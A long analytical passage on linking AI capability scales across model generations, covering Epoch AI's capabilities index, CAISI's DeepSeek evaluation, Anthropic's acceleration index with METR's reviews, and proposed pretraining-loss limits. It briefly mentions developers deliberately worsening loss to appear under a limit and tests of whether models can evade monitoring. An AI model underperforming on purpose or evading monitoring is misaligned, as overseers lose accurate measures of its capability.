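No researchers in these studies carried a scale through several generations of increasingly capable models and then checked it. Researchers could do this with open models already in storage. They would arrange benchmarks by release date and calibrate each one using only the models available when it was released. After several links, they would give the latest benchmark to models from the beginning of the chain. These models' abilities have not changed, so any average difference between their first and last scores would be an error in the chain.

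The old models would need to pass a reasonable share of the new items. Suppose 20 models each take 100 new items that are two logits too hard for them, and that their original scores came from 100 well-matched items. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the average difference between the new and original scores has a standard error of about 0.08 logits, before adding the uncertainty in the item difficulties. The trial could detect a drift of roughly 0.2 logits, about the size of the recent American decline in fourth-grade mathematics. A trial with fewer models would be less sensitive, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* notes that the spread of the models' scores matters too.

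Researchers could also test the effect of leaked questions by training some of the later models, but not others, on the anchors. If the chain used common items, the trained models would appear too capable, and the researchers would know which scores were wrong. They could then see whether the usual checks of item fit detect the leak when a tenth, half or all of the models at one step have seen the questions.

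## An index fitted to public benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, already publishes a single scale for several generations of AI models. It collects the models' scores on many benchmarks, rather than giving them all a common test, and estimates the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best explain all the scores. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the method in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

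Google DeepMind funded the paper. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach but is an independent product with public code, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, according to its *Included benchmarks*. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on scores that developers report for their own models.

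### From benchmark scores to capability

The index treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single item. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination, but it depends on how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. A small gain in capability lets a model solve many more tasks if they are all about equally hard, while scores rise slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

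Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
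| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

Raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. These figures are the increase in log-odds, 2.77, divided by each benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 sharply but barely separates those below 130 or above 160, while WeirdML covers a wider range less precisely.

Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that 0 represents blind guessing and 1 the best score possible. A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes 0.6. If a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, Epoch AI also raises the scores to compensate.

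When a model has several results on a benchmark, from different settings or amounts of thinking, Epoch AI uses the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best. It also favours models with more results, because the best of five noisy results tends to be higher than a single one.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. An earlier rule required four scores of any size. The new rule excludes, for example, a model whose only scores are 99% on four easy benchmarks, because its capability could be almost anything above a certain level.

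The original paper fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. The index now uses a Bayesian method, which calculates how plausible each combination of values is, given the scores. Epoch AI publishes the mean of each model's plausible capability values and an interval containing 90% of them. The calculation uses no release dates or computing budgets, so a trend over time cannot come from an assumption about progress.

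The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and σ the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, the standard deviation of the actual scores is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

With σ = 0.10, scores typically differ from the expected value by 10 percentage points when that value is 50%, and by 4.4 points when it is 95%. Scores on noisier benchmarks have less influence on a model's estimated capability.

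### Two models as anchors

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixed its scale with a benchmark, giving WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The index uses two models instead. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and converts every other capability with the formula

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 1.81, GPT-5's is 2.65 and the original GPT-4's is 1.60. On a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150, GPT-4's score is 130 + 20 × (−0.21) / 0.84 = 125.0. Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which uses many more benchmarks, lists GPT-4 at 126.2.

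Epoch AI applies the conversion to each set of plausible values separately, so the two anchor models always score exactly 130 and 150, with no uncertainty. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to these two.

Uncertainty about the anchors' capabilities becomes part of the other models' intervals. If new results reduced the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150, but Claude Fable 5 would rise from its September 2026 score of 162.5 to 164.2.

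Epoch AI has not promised to keep the anchors forever. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of its researchers called keeping them "the rough plan", and Epoch AI's current explanation of the index says they "may be revisited". The anchor at 150 has already changed from GPT-5 at its medium setting, in the comment, to GPT-5 at its high setting, in the December 2025 table.

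### How the index differs from TIMSS

A TIMSS point is a hundredth of the standard deviation among the pupils who defined the scale in 1995, while an ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released a little over a year apart. Because two named models define the ECI scale, near-copies of other models cannot shift its zero or unit, but errors in those two models' scores affect the whole scale. In TIMSS, an error in one pupil's result hardly mattered, because the reference group had many thousands of pupils.

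TIMSS also works with answers to individual items, while the index uses one average score per benchmark, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter the calculation as a single number. TIMSS can plot each trend item's results in two cycles and remove an item that has changed, but Epoch AI can only keep, rescale or drop a whole benchmark.

TIMSS deliberately builds overlap between its tests, assigning booklets at random and balancing the trend items by content. Epoch AI instead uses whatever scores exist. Developers can selectively report favorable results, and evaluators seldom give new models old tests. Epoch AI reduces the problem of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. To extend the scale back to 2023, it includes old benchmarks that leading models saturated long ago.

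A new TIMSS cycle does not change the published results of earlier cycles. Epoch AI, however, re-estimates everything together whenever it updates the index, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested that model again. Estimating everything together avoids a series of separate links, each with its own error. But a weak model from 2023 and a leading model from 2026 are unlikely to have informative scores on the same benchmark, so the distance between them still depends on a chain of models and benchmarks in between.

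Joint estimation also makes a stronger assumption about invariance than TIMSS does. TIMSS assumes that its trend items keep their difficulty from one cycle to the next, whereas the index gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all years.

### How far published scores have moved

Comparing Epoch AI's tables from December 2025 and September 2026 shows how much re-estimation matters in practice.

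| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 | +11.1 |

The scores of strong models changed little between the two tables. Apart from GPT-5, whose score is fixed, 33 models in both tables scored at least 140 in December. Their median change was half a point, or about two weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The largest change was 2.5 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. But small changes can reverse a close ranking. GPT-5.2 went from two points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead of it.

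Weak models' scores moved further, mostly upwards. The gap between LLaMA-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 38.6 points to 34.0, although neither model had changed. The early progress between them therefore looks about 12% smaller on the newer scale. Both anchors are far above the weakest models, so they do little to keep the lower end of the scale stable.

Part of the movement may come from different data. For the December table, Epoch AI added models from before 2023 and accepted sparser results for them. The September table leaves these models out. Epoch AI found that adding them hardly changed the rankings, but said individual scores might have shifted.

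Anyone who cites an ECI score should therefore give its date. Revisions are usually small for comparisons among recent models, but larger for the score differences that a long-term trend depends on.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI has published several estimates of how quickly the best score has risen. The table converts the paper's units into ECI points, using the 0.84-unit gap between the two anchor models.

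| Analysis | Slower rate, points a year | Faster rate, points a year | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8.4 | 16.4 | A break in April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 data | 8.3 (90% interval 6 to 11) | 15.5 (13 to 18) | A break on 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 data | 6 | 14 | Non-reasoning or reasoning models |

The December analysis fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The second line was 1.85 times as steep as the first, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines scored better than one on both AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, two lines scored better in 90% of the resamples on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

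The date of the break is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024, just after the interval ends. The method may have placed the break too early. It fits connected lines, which cannot show a sudden jump, so if the best score jumped in September, the steeper line would have to start before then to reach the new level.

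The September 2026 analysis avoids this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line covers 10 record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line covers 13 models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the reasoning line to 3 December 2026 gives a predicted score of 168.8 for a model that sets a record on that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

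These three analyses rely on largely the same benchmark data, so they don't independently confirm one another. In the paper's own tests on simulated data with steady progress, its method for detecting accelerations falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. The December analysis did not compare its two lines with a smooth exponential curve, which could also explain faster growth in later years. Growth in METR's time horizons also appears to have sped up in 2024, but METR's results are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so future agreement between the two measures will be weaker evidence.

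All these growth rates also assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. There is reason to doubt this, because when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores equally well. A rise from 85% to 95% is three times as large as one from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but the same size on the straight line. Overlap between benchmarks probably keeps the two versions of the scale from diverging much.

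Users' impressions do not clearly support the linear reading either. With older models included, the researchers estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0. They acknowledge that many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, and that the estimates for early models are less reliable.

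### How well one number explains the scores

The paper's statistical model explains 86% of the variation in the 1,324 scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Sampling error alone would be about three points for an AI system that answers 70% of the questions correctly on a 200-question benchmark. Much of the remaining error probably comes from differences in how evaluators ran the tests and from strengths and weaknesses that a single number cannot represent.

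The overall rate of progress did not depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time after removing some benchmarks at random. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This test cannot detect a bias shared by most of the benchmarks, such as the emphasis on mathematics and reasoning that the researchers suspect in their collection.

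They also looked for signs that developers train models to do well on particular tests. They compared benchmarks from 2024 and later that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of a similar size. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

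### When related benchmarks count twice

If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, the halves would count as two benchmarks and together have roughly twice the original's influence on the index. Suppose a model's scores on three equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 156 for coding, 148 for mathematics and 146 for science, giving an overall estimate of about 150. Splitting the coding benchmark would raise that estimate to about 151.5, even though the model had not answered any new questions.

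Ho and colleagues raise this problem themselves. It matters because the current list contains related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The second in each pair adds some new evidence, but less than an unrelated benchmark would. Epoch AI already prevents double counting in one clear case. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, only the newer score counts.

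Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose a more general solution. They use a language model to measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are, from nearly 0 for unrelated benchmarks to 1 for identical ones. For each benchmark, they add up its similarity to every benchmark in the collection, including itself, and set its weight to 1 divided by the total. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of almost 1. Four copies of the same benchmark each get a weight of a quarter, so together they count as one benchmark.

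Lin and Lin tested the weights on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They entered some benchmarks a second time, as if they were new, and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights.

The advantage can reverse when models have taken different benchmarks. If a model has a score on only one of four copies, that score still has a weight of a quarter, so the group counts for too little. Lin and Lin therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has taken. In their tests, this removed the reversal.

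The weights did not make predictions noticeably more accurate. In the larger of two tests, the models' estimated abilities had an average rank correlation of 0.802 with their results on benchmarks left out of the calculation, compared with 0.799 under equal weights. The weights are useful because they prevent anyone from changing a ranking by adding near-duplicate benchmarks. The same tests support Epoch AI's decision to collect widely, because replacing a selected set of ten benchmarks with the full collection raised the correlation from 0.765 to 0.802.

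### What an average score leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses average scores because Ho and colleagues wanted to cover a wide range of tasks, and results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Nobody can therefore use the index's data to check whether the questions within a benchmark have kept their difficulty.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions. A later version is no more capable, but 20 of the questions have leaked into its training data. It passes all 20 of those, where the earlier version passed 12, so its score rises to 68%. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, that rise corresponds to 4.4 ECI points. The average looks like ordinary progress, but results for individual questions would show a sudden improvement on the leaked ones and none on the rest.

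The index still allows a rougher check. If one benchmark leaks and the others do not, newer models will score higher on it than their other results predict. This check fails if many benchmarks leak at about the same time.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the result for every question along with the average. It compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro. The newer models generally scored higher, although MMLU-Pro is the harder test. The averages cannot show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from contamination.

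The researchers also built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It shows that such data can be shared in a standard format, but each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, and some have too few for reliable calibration. Publishing the questions could make contamination worse. Evaluators could avoid this by releasing only a code for each question and whether each model passed it, which is enough to fit the curves.

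### Specialised models

The differences between actual and predicted scores show that developers' models have different strengths. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models identify places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on images.

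Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it uses a form of fixed-parameter calibration, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates every model's capability from its results in one domain. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

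These scores cannot show whether mathematics has progressed faster than other skills. Suppose every model's mathematical ability M is exactly twice its general capability C. The log-odds of its score on a mathematics benchmark are

α(M − D) = α(2C − D) = 2α(C − D/2)

The general index has only one ability measure, C, so it gives the benchmark a slope of 2α and a difficulty of D/2. When Epoch AI then estimates mathematical ability with these values, the result is C again, because the steeper slope has already accounted for the faster progress. TIMSS can show mathematics and science achievement changing at different rates because it gives each subject its own reference group results and its own links.

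### Benchmarks too hard to place

When even the best models score close to zero on a benchmark, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit the results. Suppose the strongest model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is then about 169 if the slope is 0.21, but about 199 if the slope is 0.08. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

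The estimate improves once stronger models begin to solve more of the tasks. Until then, the uncertainty also affects the top models' scores, because only the hardest benchmarks can still separate those models. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the 90% interval is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 and 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1. This is partly because GPT-5.1 is very close to the anchor at 150, while Claude Fable 5 is more than 12 points above it.

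## How a government evaluator and an AI developer use linked scales

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, uses item response theory to estimate how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs its own version of Epoch AI's index to check whether its progress is speeding up. Both institutions care about differences between scores, which can change considerably with the choice of tests.

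### CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the American frontier. The result serves as general information for policymakers, and CAISI attached no rule or threshold to it.

CAISI chose the one-parameter (Rasch) model, in which every task has the same discrimination, because it is simple and predicts results well. The calculation used 35 models and the individual tasks of 16 benchmarks. Each of five domains had the same weight, and so did each benchmark within a domain. CAISI published results for DeepSeek on nine benchmarks:

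| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
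| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| | **CAISI score** | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the benchmarks use tasks that are not public. CAISI built PortBench to test whether models can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, it used a set of puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

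CAISI gave the models the same agent software and fixed budgets of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the cybersecurity tasks, and half that for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty installation. Fixed budgets make the comparison fairer, but they can lower the scores of models that would do better with more tokens. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably partly because of limits like these.

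On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so one logit is about 182 points. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds of success are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). GPT-5.5 should therefore have a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, and a 58% chance where DeepSeek has a 10% chance. CAISI calls the points "Elo", after the chess ratings in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten and 200 points multiply them by 3.16. If CAISI rounded 3.16 down to three, the ratio between the two models' odds is closer to 14.

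The percentages in the table look much closer than that. GPT-5.5's overall odds are 5.2 times DeepSeek's on the cybersecurity tasks, 4.5 times on PortBench and 1.3 times on FrontierScience, and the two models are level on PUMaC. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks always shows a smaller ratio than a single task would, but this probably can't explain why the ratio varies so much between benchmarks. DeepSeek seems nearly as good as GPT-5.5 at some kinds of work and far behind at others, and the 460-point gap is an average over both.

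### From points to months

To convert scores into time, CAISI plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and fitted a straight line to each group. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so this simpler comparison gives the same lag.

Matching models this way requires only that their scores be in the right order, so it avoids Lewis's objection that equal distances on a scale may not represent equal amounts of capability. The objection still applies to the fitted lines, which depend on those distances.

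If GPT-5 is at about 800 points, the American frontier gained some 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's score is ±28 points, equal to half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks matters far more than this margin of error. DeepSeek's own published results put its model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

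A good argument for CAISI's figure is that CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores and included tasks that could not have leaked, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish.

But a set of benchmarks committed to in advance can still be unrepresentative. DeepSeek's lag comes mostly from CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, none of which DeepSeek had reported. Under CAISI's weights, these three count for half of the total across the nine benchmarks in the table, compared with a third if every benchmark counted equally. All four models score at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests do little to offset these three. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity result from a subset of the tasks.

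The results do not show that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. Its score falls from 74% on SWE-bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini's score falls by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply. DeepSeek also did badly on the cybersecurity tasks, which come from an existing university platform. A real weakness in long practical tasks and abstract puzzles would explain these results at least as well as contamination. In that case, both estimates could be right, with DeepSeek two months behind on the work its developer measured and eight months behind on CAISI's broader selection.

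CAISI published its formula, weighting rule and scores, and anyone can rerun DeepSeek on the public benchmarks, even years from now. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench or recompute the score of 800, because CAISI did not release results for individual tasks or state what fixes the zero of its scale. Without those details, nobody else can add a new model to the scale. CAISI promised a fuller account of the method.

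### The slope of Anthropic's index

Anthropic needs to measure its own pace of progress because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing that research.

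Anthropic described the index, now called the AECI, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and changed the wording a day later to distinguish it from Epoch AI's public version. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of that part of the system card, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, together with Epoch AI's public data. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of data are weakly linked. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with the public ones.

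To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result for Mythos Preview depended heavily on where Anthropic put the break:

| Break at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
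| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

These ratios are just below, exactly at and far above the threshold of two. The highest is the least reliable, because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6. If a line joined just those two models, a two-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope by 12 points a year. If the line instead joined Mythos Preview to Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before it, the same error would change the slope by four points a year.

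An error of that size is quite possible. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was uncertain, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks would have raised or lowered it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an essay whose title describes the steepest slope, extrapolates the faster pace but does not consider it likely to continue.

Even a reliable slope does not show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the rise to advances by its human researchers, which would mean that the second condition of the threshold was not met.

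### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first saw results from Anthropic's index while reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Because Claude models had saturated most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low.

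Anthropic had also privately shared index results and other material. METR considered this meaningful further evidence of low risk, but still relied on outside evidence for its conclusion. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. A steeper slope could reveal such acceleration, which a survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would probably miss. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but removed nothing from it.

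METR had much more access for its autumn assessment. It estimated that progress on the AECI had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's broader conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence.

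Readers cannot judge this conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

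The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), accepts the acceleration but proposes a different cause. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company's progress doubled in speed only once, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect of reasoning training, a year later. Because these scores are public, outsiders can check that Anthropic's slope changed without relying on the AECI. The cause matters for the policy because an acceleration due to a new training method would not meet its second condition.

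### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. It measures how poorly a model predicts each token of unseen text, on average, before further training teaches it to reason or act as an assistant, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, which means that the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of about 40%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss was 0.761 and the typical probability was 47%.

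Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, set partly by loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. The proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732.

OpenAI came close to following the maxim about not changing the measure. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it tested 13 models on one fixed set of its own code. Every model took the same test, so OpenAI did not need to link one generation to the next. Loss also has no 100% ceiling where models' scores would bunch up, although some uncertainty about what comes next in a text always remains.

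Small differences in measurement can still spoil the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. The set of held-out code was also small.

The problem is larger between companies. Suppose two models have the same total loss, 120, on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75, although the second predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim points out that Claude models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so the raw figures would make Anthropic look much closer to any common limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

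Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and published the company's own loss figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

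| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The two measures also differ on the recent pace of progress. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Epoch AI's index did not speed up nearly as much.

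Kaplan also objects that developers, who normally want high benchmark scores, would want their models to look weaker under a limit. They could make pretraining loss worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, and recover the lost ability later. To lower a score on finished products, however, they would have to sell a worse product or lie. He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

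He therefore proposes using several measures together. Loss would remain as an early warning. The others would be an index that scores finished models (such as the ECI), tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans still are. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

Of these measures, only the index links models given different tests. Loss stays comparable within a company as long as the text and the tokens stay the same. The tests of evasion will have to become harder as models improve, so comparing their results over several generations will require repeating some items across versions or testing some of the same models on successive versions.

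### Do the scales agree?

The public index and Anthropic's version rank the models in the next table in the same order. The public scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 are Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, and the score for o3 is its figure from December 2025. The public score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a reader's comment on a post in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026).

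| Model | Public ECI | AECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 127 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 149 | +2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 169.9 | +7.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 173 | 179.4 | +6.4 |

The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 is 32.5 points on the public index and 39.9 on Anthropic's. Uncertainty in the public score probably does not explain the difference, because Anthropic's score for Fable 5, 169.9, is well outside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 159 to 166. Someone who mistook Anthropic's score for a public one would credit Fable 5 with an extra half year of progress, at the recent public rate of 14 points a year.

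Part of the difference may come from how Anthropic ran the models. It tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public configuration. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the AECI could therefore reflect the settings as much as the models. Anthropic's internal benchmarks may also suit its own models better.

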